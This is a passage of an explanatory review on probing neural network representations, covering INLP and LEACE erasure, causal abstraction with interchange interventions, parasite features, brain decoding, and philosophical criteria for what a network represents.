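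The transfer was only partial, though. The probe's predictions in the new style had the wrong scale, which made their R² as low as −58.8. After rescaling, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. For CLIP, the random copy transferred almost as well as the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.34.

Although DINOv3 does better than a random network on these tests, it does not do clearly better than its own input pixels, which also weakens the case that training produced this structure. A linear probe on the raw pixels of the same scenes, reduced to 32 × 32, had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than DINOv3's. The positions explained 42 percent of the attainable variance in the pixels, compared with 31 percent in DINOv3's summary vector, averaged over both styles.

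On some simpler images, random networks scored higher than pretrained ones. For dSprites, a collection of single white shapes on a black background, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.09 with pretrained weights and 0.61 with random ones. The random network's activations varied along only about two directions, and most of that variation followed the factors. In two of six comparisons on such collections, which network scored higher depended on how the researchers encoded the factors as numbers.

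The scores don't measure a model's quality either. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Larger models may represent more besides the positions. Across all the pretrained transformers and image datasets, including photographs of celebrities, the factors explained at most 53 percent of the attainable variance.

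Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration understate features that are rare, have little variance or share directions in superposition. Both measures also give low scores to curved codes. The circle of weekdays, for example, would score low if the factor were a number from 0 to 6, but much higher if it were the cosine and sine of an angle, which is how Kutluozen and colleagues encode cyclic factors.

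They did not test language models, but they expect the same tests to work there once researchers specify the factors, and they mention the board directions in Othello-GPT as a candidate. Othello suits the method because the contents of the squares and the player to move describe a position completely. Ordinary text has no such list of factors, so a low reverse score on a language model might only mean that the researchers had listed few of the factors it represents.

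## Must the model use the information for it to count?

A probe only reads activations, so its score can't show whether the network uses the property. Suppose a layer holds (a, b, ab) for bits a and b, and every later weight on ab is zero. A linear probe decodes a XOR b perfectly, but changing ab has no effect on the network's output. An MLP probe that decodes a XOR b from (a, b) doesn't show whether the network uses it either. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the training task or the activations.

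### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) changed the training task for natural language inference networks, which decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI collection, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose an answer. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

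For comparison, they trained the same types of network on samples of the same size from the full collection. An MLP probe with 200 hidden units then predicted each property from the networks' sentence vectors. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, for networks trained on data in which the property varied and for networks trained on data in which it was constant. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

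| Sentence vector | Tense, varied / constant | Subject number, varied / constant | Object number, varied / constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum of each activation | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

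Holding a property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense was only 61 to 64 percent, but was again about the same whether or not tense varied.

Ravichander and colleagues selected sentences using automatic rules that agreed with existing tense labels 89 percent of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. Their artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b started with the same letter, which is the opposite of XOR. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the c considerably better than chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks solved the task equally well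 but kept less information about the c, so spare capacity may be one reason that networks retain information that the task doesn't require.

### Deleting a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, changed the activations instead. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting them from its vectors should make its predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

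1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. For a yes-or-no property, it has one weight vector w.
2. Remove the part of every vector h that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this gives (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), and the classifier's weighted sum is now zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. It may find another direction that predicts the property, so remove that one too.
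4. Stop when no new classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.

With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

They first applied this to BERT's final vectors for words that were visible in the input. BERT identified about 94 percent of these words correctly before any removal. All numbers except the directions are percentages:

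| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
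| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of decodable information that the rest of the network doesn't need. A linear probe identifies them far more accurately than guessing, but removing them slightly improves word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information does much more damage than the random control. The result for dependency labels is less informative because removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and losing almost any 738 would severely damage word prediction.

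Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. They print a rank correlation of 8.5, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. The figures in the table give a correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy. But raw accuracy overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since always giving the most common label is right 86 percent of the time. If we instead rank the probes by their gain over that baseline, the correlation is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation, and the loss also follows the number of removed directions exactly. The phrase boundaries therefore support the conclusion better than the correlation does.

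When Elazar and colleagues hid a word from BERT, it predicted the word with 57 percent accuracy. Removing information about coarse parts of speech from its representations lowered this to 33 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55. Accuracy fell most for particles, such as the "to" in "to go", from 96 percent to 19. It fell almost as far for conjunctions, from 78 to 4. Where BERT had predicted words such as "and" and "of", it now predicted words such as "rotate" and "say". Accuracy for nouns fell only from 43 to 34, plausibly because knowing that the missing word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, while knowing that it is a conjunction leaves few.

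Removing information from a layer tests only whether the model uses it after that layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made little difference, but removing it from some middle layers did more harm, so BERT may have finished using it by the last layer.

INLP can also remove more than intended. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network and retrained the part after the removal. Accuracy on visible words recovered to 97 percent when the removed labels were coarse parts of speech, but only to 74 percent when they were dependency labels.

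Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, used INLP to strengthen properties as well as weaken them. They looked for directions in Llama3-8B-Instruct's activations from which one can predict whether its instructions ask for a certain style, and scaled the components along those directions up or down. For emoji, scaling up strengthened the style in the answers by 71 percent, and scaling down weakened it by 54 percent. For refusing requests, the changes at the same layer were +1 and −4 percent, and neither was statistically significant.

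### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP removed 264 directions to delete twelve part-of-speech labels. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that removes the linear information in a single step. For a yes-or-no property, it does the following:

1. Measure how the activations vary together (their covariance matrix Σ) and how each activation varies with the label.
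2. Rescale the vectors so that the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
3. Remove the one direction along which the whitened vectors vary with the label.
4. Undo the whitening.

In symbols, with μ for the average vector, P for the projection onto the direction in step 3 and Σ⁺ for the inverse of Σ (or its nearest equivalent if Σ has none):

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P (Σ⁺)^(1/2) (h − μ)

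After LEACE edits the vectors, no activation covaries with the label, so the "yes" and "no" vectors have the same average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this linear guardedness, meaning that a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can do no better than one that ignores the vector. LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the vectors of any method that applies a linear map and a shift.

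The guarantee applies to the probe's loss, but not to every measure of success. For example, if the "no" cases all lie at 0 and the "yes" cases lie at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, but a "yes" case still ranks above a "no" case two times out of three.

Nor does the guarantee cover nonlinear probes. For the vector (a, b), the "yes" and "no" cases of XOR both average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing, and an MLP can decode XOR as before. For (a, b, ab), LEACE leaves a and b alone and replaces ab with (a + b)/2 − 1/4:

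| a | b | Third activation before | Third activation after | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | no |

After LEACE, the third activation averages 0.25 whether XOR is 0 or 1. LEACE has deleted the product that the network computed, but an MLP probe can compute it again from a and b. The mutual information between the activations and XOR is 1 bit both before and after the erasure.

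A network's later layers can recover a property after a linear erasure. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy for visible words. Later layers can compute only from what they receive, so the information must have survived in a nonlinear form or in the vectors of neighbouring words. If a network still predicts words well after a linear erasure, it may therefore still be using the property.

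Removing nonlinear information as well would not be a better test of whether BERT uses parts of speech. A word alone usually determines its part of speech, so a vector statistically independent of part of speech can't identify the word. BERT would then predict words badly even if it didn't use parts of speech as such.

### Inflated scores or incomplete removal?

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) shows how this affects the interpretation of probes. Steier wanted to know how much models that predict molecular properties encode about a molecule's geometry, the arrangement of its atoms. A molecule's composition, meaning its elements and their proportions, also predicts many properties, so he tried to remove that information from the activations first. He described each of 2,000 small organic molecules by its shares of five elements and its number of atoms. He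 then fitted a linear regression from these six numbers to the activations and subtracted the predictions. Apart from a constant shift, this is the version of LEACE used when the true labels are available.

To test the removal, Steier probed what was left for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. One probe was ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The other used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The table gives each probe's R²:

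| Model | Ridge regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated because he thinks the trees are powerful enough to reconstruct the composition signal he had removed. He argues that only linear probes give a faithful result, and he recommends them for any study that first removes a property linearly.

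The rival reading is that the information was never removed, since a probe can't predict atomic mass for new molecules from vectors that contain no information about it. Steier himself explains that linear regression removes only the linear part and leaves nonlinear functions of composition behind. The ridge result was also nearly guaranteed mathematically, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares and the subtraction removes all covariance with those shares. A linear probe therefore has to score about zero, no matter how much information about composition remains.

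The rival reading is right about what the vectors contain. Steier's advice still makes sense for measuring geometry that a linear probe can detect, since a tree probe's score would mix geometry with leftover composition. But a low score from a linear probe can't prove that a property is gone, which matters when someone erases a sensitive attribute to stop a later system from using it.

Steier's results for ANI-2x show why the distinction matters. He probed for the energy gap between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals. After the removal, ridge regression reached an R² of 0.331 and an MLP reached 0.784, a difference Steier attributes to nonlinearly encoded geometry. But by his calculation, composition accounts for 0.389 of the variance, which leaves at most 0.611 for everything else. The MLP's score exceeds that, so some of it must come from the part of the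 variance that composition predicts.

The removal step could add information about composition, because it uses each molecule's true composition. If an activation took only whole-number values and the regression subtracted 0.3 for each unit of some element, the decimals would reveal the amount of that element. Ordinary LEACE avoids this because it changes each vector without using that vector's label.

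Steier's strongest evidence about geometry comes from a test that needs no erasure. The test used 38,784 pairs of structural isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Given the difference between the two molecules' vectors, a linear classifier predicted which molecule had the larger energy gap. It was right for 94.6 percent of pairs with the best model and 66.5 percent with the worst. Composition can't explain this because it is identical within each pair. For the same reason, erasing composition subtracts the same thing from both vectors and leaves their difference unchanged, so the test doesn't show that the erasure worked.

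### Swapping activations and causal abstraction

Deleting a property can show that it matters, but not what the network does with it. Causal abstraction makes a more specific claim, that the network carries out a certain algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the network L and the algorithm H as sets of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω does the same for interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

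τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which replace some of the model's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another. For example, an algorithm might check whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, then answer yes if the two results agree.

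1. Run it on a base input, such as (red, red, blue, green). The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (red, blue, green, green). The left pair doesn't match.
3. Put the source's left result into the base run. Now neither pair matches, so the results agree and the answer is yes.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether its answer also becomes yes.

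The share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The network may not store the left result in particular neurons, so researchers need an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

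In distributed alignment search, a common method, φ is a rotation, trained until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because φ is a rotation, the chosen coordinates span a linear subspace. Researchers can use a nonlinear φ to look for information encoded in other ways, so they have to choose between linear and nonlinear maps, much as they do with probes.

### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

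Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs have different activation vectors.
- In every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
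- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a φ that makes every interchange intervention produce the output the algorithm predicts. This is roughly because each vector identifies its input, so φ can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm and store each one in separate coordinates. Swapping coordinates then creates a new combination, which φ⁻¹ can map to a vector that produces the required output. The map performs the algorithm's computation, much as an MLP probe can compute XOR itself.

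Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using the equality task above and a small network that solved it with over 99 percent accuracy. With rotations, the swaps worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the intermediate results are no longer available there. With a nonlinear map, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Even on an untrained network, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy. But the maps could not match every algorithm in practice. For one that first copies x₁, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with all types of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

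The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names occur and then picks the right one, here Juana. The Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear maps still matched the algorithm to all of them, although less accurately for the two small trained models. For models with random weights, the match was perfect at every size.

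The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Their perfect scores show how much the map can contribute. The map is trained to produce the right output after a swap, so it can learn to produce vectors that make even a random network output the right name. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board using a probe trained only to decode it, so the probe's effect on the network's moves was a more independent test.

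A causal test therefore needs a restriction on the map, just as a probing result needs a restriction on the probe. This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps may miss features that the network stores nonlinearly, but success with an unrestricted nonlinear map is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect that features are stored linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to balance the two.

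### Generalisation as a restriction

One reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data but failed on sentences with new names. This suggests that the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. The test is demanding, but its result depends on which inputs the experimenter holds out.

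Early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to those of the computation. Critics objected that such mappings are far too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues add that loose rules for mappings would also lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They also argue that researchers should judge mappings by how well they generalise and predict.

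Another reply is to compare results across maps. As the Pythia model with 410 million parameters trained, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while that of an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this gives an intuitive reason to favour the linear map, but not a formal justification. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

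### Linear maps can also mislead

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that restricting the map to linear functions or rotations is not enough. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and give it no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. They then test a false rule, that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

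Suppose the model has another direction that controls the verb, with −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". "The man next to the counter" has the coordinates (−1, −0.5) for gender and verb, and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). A rotation can pick out the diagonal direction between the two axes. Replacing the man's position along this diagonal with the woman's adds (1, 1) to his vector, which becomes (0, 0.5), so the model now continues with "are". The change in the gender neuron has no effect, but the swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in the verb coordinate.

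Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe what they call a parasite feature, which connects a direction that reveals a property with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

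In the gender example, researchers can expose the false rule more simply by running the model without any intervention. The model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but the rule predicts "are". This check would not catch a false account that agrees with the model on every ordinary input. To catch one, researchers also need evidence that the two directions are connected in the model's own computation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently.

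## What do theories of representation require beyond decodability?

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, because in a seasonal climate a tree normally adds one ring a year. Philosophers usually deny that the rings represent the age, because nothing in the tree reads them and a missing ring in a year of severe drought isn't an error. A fuel gauge carries information about the level in the tank, but it also has the function of showing that level to the driver, who relies on it. If the needle sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, the gauge is wrong.

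A successful probe shows that an activation vector carries information, but counting a tree's rings also shows that the tree carries information about its age. Many theories of representation therefore also require a user, often called a consumer, and the possibility of error. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) summarises the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a representation carries information in a suitable format and has the function of carrying it. The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) also define representation by function.

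Nicholas Shea developed a more detailed account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). As *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes it, a component represents a property if its correlation with the property helps explain how the system performs a task, and if learning or natural selection has made that performance stable. For a neural network, training is the obvious candidate for this stabilizing process, but a language model may first learn to predict words and then be trained further on something else. Harding notes that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too.

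### The cost of extracting information

Dretske's requirement that information be in a suitable format raises the question of when information is ready for use. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most readers have to calculate to get it from the phrase. Someone who has memorised the powers of five does not, so how much calculation is needed depends on the reader as well as on the text.

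*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) measures how explicit information is by the effort needed to access it. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) quotes Kirsh's claim that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". Kirsh requires, among other things, that a system can easily separate the symbols, identify each one and read it in constant time (time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem).

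Kirsh's measure of explicitness is the philosophical counterpart of probe complexity. By this measure, XOR is more explicit in (a, b, ab) than in (a, b), and the first symbol in an onion code is more explicit than the later ones. Kirsh counts the work that the system itself must do, whereas probe complexity measures the work of an outside classifier.

Extraction in constant time is a poor test of whether a transformer represents information explicitly. Transformers process every token with the same number of layers, so anything the later layers extract takes a fixed number of steps. One would have to count layers or hidden units instead. The constant-time test is also too strict for language, because readers need more time for longer sentences, so hardly any English sentence would count as stating its meaning explicitly.

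Steiner objects to defining explicitness by ease of access, because access depends on the system's abilities and he wants to know about the state that stores the information. Part of the visual system may hold information that guides behaviour even though the rest of the brain can't access it. Ease of access also fails to distinguish information that is active now from information that the system could retrieve. In a language model, this is roughly the difference between an activation for the current sentence and a fact stored in the weights.

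Steiner proposes that information is explicit when a distinct physical structure currently has the function of carrying it. Such structures may share neurons as long as they don't overlap completely, so features in superposition could qualify. A defender of Kirsh could reply that we can identify a structure's function only by finding out what can use it, so applying Steiner's criterion still depends on access.

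### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers on brain activity, often recorded with scans. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels, and the changes in each voxel indirectly reflect the activity of many neurons. Ritchie and colleagues criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents.

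Defenders of the dictum argue that a linear classifier resembles a neuron that adds up its inputs. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier can be biologically plausible and still be "greedy", meaning that it can use any weighted sum that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses that sum.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neurons respond to the orientation of edges. Neurons with similar preferences form columns about 2 millimetres wide in humans. Voxels are typically larger than that, so they should blur the columns together, yet classifiers can decode orientation from them. This may be because voxels sample the columns unevenly, because V1's map of the visual field favours some orientations, or because the classifiers pick up activity caused by the edges of the image. So even where the brain represents a property, a classifier may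 detect it through something other than that representation.

Comparing decoding accuracy between brain regions doesn't show which one represents a feature more strongly. In one study, classifiers identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and 65 percent from V5/MT+, a region that specialises in motion. Yet most neurons in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Failure to decode a feature can also mislead. In macaques, researchers could not decode face identity from scans of certain regions, although recordings from single neurons show that those regions strongly represent face identity.

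Decoding can also succeed when the brain and the experimenter use different codes. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This works because the two forms are systematically related. For example, the last binary digit is 1 exactly when the last decimal digit is odd.

Ritchie and colleagues would add a model of how people use the information. Signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, predicts faster responses to stimuli further from the boundary between two categories. In two studies of object recognition, people responded faster when the brain's response to an image was further from a classifier's boundary. This links the arrangement of brain activity patterns to behaviour, which decoding accuracy alone does not do.

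The proposal faces an objection that Ritchie and colleagues themselves raise against simpler links to behaviour. A region may hold information that correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain doesn't use that region as its source. The region could copy the distances between patterns from another region and predict response times just as well. Ritchie and colleagues think badly formatted information is an implausible explanation for such a specific match, but only an intervention could show that the region affects the response.

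The brain-imaging evidence applies only partly to artificial networks. Voxel size isn't a problem there, because a probe can read the same numbers that the next layer receives. But a probe can still pick up information that the network doesn't use. For example, a linear probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, although removing them did not harm word prediction.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

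Harding applies the philosophical criteria to language models. In her example, developers have trained BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for a layer's activations on a given task:

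- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activation vector for a particular input can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Probes test the first criterion. To test the second, Harding describes an "ablate" intervention, which removes the information that the later layers decode and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the system uses the information, its performance should fall. A "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation by replacing the wrong value of the property with the right one. If BERT then accepts the sentence about waltzes, that is good reason to think it had misrepresented the word.

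The last test separates the network's mistakes from the probe's. A probe may label "waltzes" a verb because the network treats it as one or because the probe is inaccurate. According to Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. The cause may be a fault in earlier layers or an input unlike the training data, though some philosophers don't count the second case as misrepresentation.

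Harding's tests are idealised, and she treats existing methods as approximations of them. Erasure can leave some of the information behind or remove more than intended. A network may also contain a second copy of the information elsewhere, so removing the copy it normally uses might not reduce its performance.

A more basic objection is that the second criterion depends on the task the experimenter chooses. BERT's last layer would fail this criterion for phrase boundaries if the task is word prediction, but would pass if someone trained a phrase detector on the same vectors. One can reply that representation is supposed to explain how a system performs some task, so a different task may need a different explanation. On this view, "BERT represents phrase boundaries" is neither true nor false until someone names the task. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for theories of representation,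 not as a complete definition.

### Probes for belief

A representation must meet further requirements to count as a belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two probing methods meant to reveal whether a language model takes a statement to be true. The methods failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from statements to their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann still rejected several arguments that language models have no beliefs, and treated whether they do as an empirical question.

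In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Coherence requires, for instance, that a model assigning a probability of 0.8 to a statement assign 0.2 to its negation. A probe that detects only whether a city matches a country would fail this requirement because it would give a statement and its negation the same score.

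People's beliefs are often inconsistent, so if the standards were strict requirements, people might not have beliefs either. Accuracy is also an awkward standard for finding false beliefs, because training a probe on correct labels rewards it for matching the truth even where the model is mistaken. The standards work better as matters of degree. Evidence about how the model uses the representation can then show whether a disagreement between probe and label is the model's error.

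### Relative to which reader?

On a deflationary view, the only facts about what a vector contains are facts about what a given reader can extract from it and how much computation that takes. Waszek (2023) discusses an early version of this idea, Herbert Simon's claim that two representations can be equivalent in information but differ computationally. Usable information makes the dependence on the reader exact because it is defined only relative to a stated family V. On this view, the question of whether ELMo's vector contains the type of a name is incomplete until the reader is specified.

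An example from Davies and Khakzar supports the deflationary view. Developers can freeze an image encoder and train a language model to write captions from its vectors. The language model is both a very powerful probe and a consumer of the vectors. Before the developers attach it, the system may not use information about, say, the colour of a car. Afterwards the captions depend on that information, although the encoder's vectors are the same.

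A vector's content plausibly depends more on how the network's later layers use it than on what an experimenter's probe can extract from it. When a network is trained as a whole, its earlier and later layers adapt to each other, whereas the probe is added afterwards. The later layers also provide a standard of error, because the vector can lead them to a wrong output. If a vector represented whatever any layer or probe could extract from it, it would be unclear whether an error lay in the vector or in how it was read.

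A deflationist can accept all of this and say that the later layers are simply the reader that matters for explaining the network's behaviour. The two sides would then predict the same experimental results and disagree only about whether to reserve the word "represents" for what those layers read.

### What counts as a feature?

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Interpretability researchers use it for a variable in the algorithm that a network carries out, a direction in activation space, or a human concept such as "Arabic text". These need not coincide. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a forum post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls the directions "atoms" to distinguish them from the features they may represent.

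Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six directions. A sparse autoencoder that can learn more than six might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". With enough capacity, it could learn one direction for every example in its training data. Those directions would describe the activations very well without explaining how the network handles colour or shape. Finding more directions therefore doesn't always bring researchers closer to the variables the network uses.

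Some variables may not match any human concept. For example, a program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step, and the counter makes sense only to someone who understands the program. The post adapts a remark of Wittgenstein's to say that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. This view is close to Harding's second criterion, but it also implies that one direction can mean different things in different computations.

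A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a feature. The post takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and applies it to AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a very deep search, even if no single state encodes the reasons. A probe for those reasons could fail although the program reliably acts on them.

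Defining features as the network's own variables seems the most principled choice, but those variables are hard to identify even in tiny networks. One well-studied network adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers first described its hidden layer as multiplying sines and cosines, then later found that it approximates an integral. The first description was right about the result but did not explain how the network computed it.

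Human concepts are easier to work with, but the experimenter's choice of concept can determine the result, as it did with "black" and "mine" in Othello. Defining features as directions avoids that problem but excludes other formats by definition. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that networks may use several formats, so features may not all take the same form.

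### Three cases

The criteria lead to different conclusions about an encrypted message, named entities in ELMo and the colour of discs in Othello-GPT. Suppose a general sends an encrypted plan of attack to an officer who has the key.

| Criterion | Encrypted plan | ELMo, type of name | Othello-GPT, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearly decodable | no | largely | no |
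| Cheap to extract | only with the key | largely | yes, given owner and turn |
| Used, and can be wrong | yes, for the officer | unknown for word prediction | probably not |

Mutual information is too permissive a test of whether a representation contains a feature. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that a different arbitrary integer for each sentence would have as much mutual information with the feature as BERT's vectors do.

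A general's encrypted plan, sent to an officer, shows that linear decodability is not necessary for representation on a functional theory. The message has a consumer, because the officer decrypts it and acts on it, and it can be wrong, because the general may have written the wrong date. An enemy who intercepts the message can't read it, but its function is the same. A deflationist would say only that the plan is available to the officer and not to the enemy. For Kirsh, too, the plan is far more explicit for the officer than for the enemy, although the officer still has to decrypt it.

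A linear probe can extract much of the information about named entities from ELMo's vectors, but this does not show that ELMo itself uses the type of a name to predict words. Removing this information from BERT harmed word prediction, but Liu and colleagues did not run this test on ELMo. If developers train a name tagger on ELMo's vectors, the combined system does use the information, and it can err by treating "Washington" as a place when the sentence is about the president. Whether ELMo meets Harding's criteria could therefore depend on whether it is assessed as a language model or as part of a tagger.

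In Othello-GPT, colour is the XOR of owner and turn, so by Kirsh's criterion it is only slightly less explicit than ownership. Theories based on use distinguish the two more sharply, because the network seems to compute its moves from ownership. On Shea's account, ownership is then the better candidate for what the activations represent, because it explains the network's success. If a later experiment found a part of the network that uses colour regardless of whose turn it is, colour would also meet the use requirement, even though no linear probe could read it at the layers studied so far.
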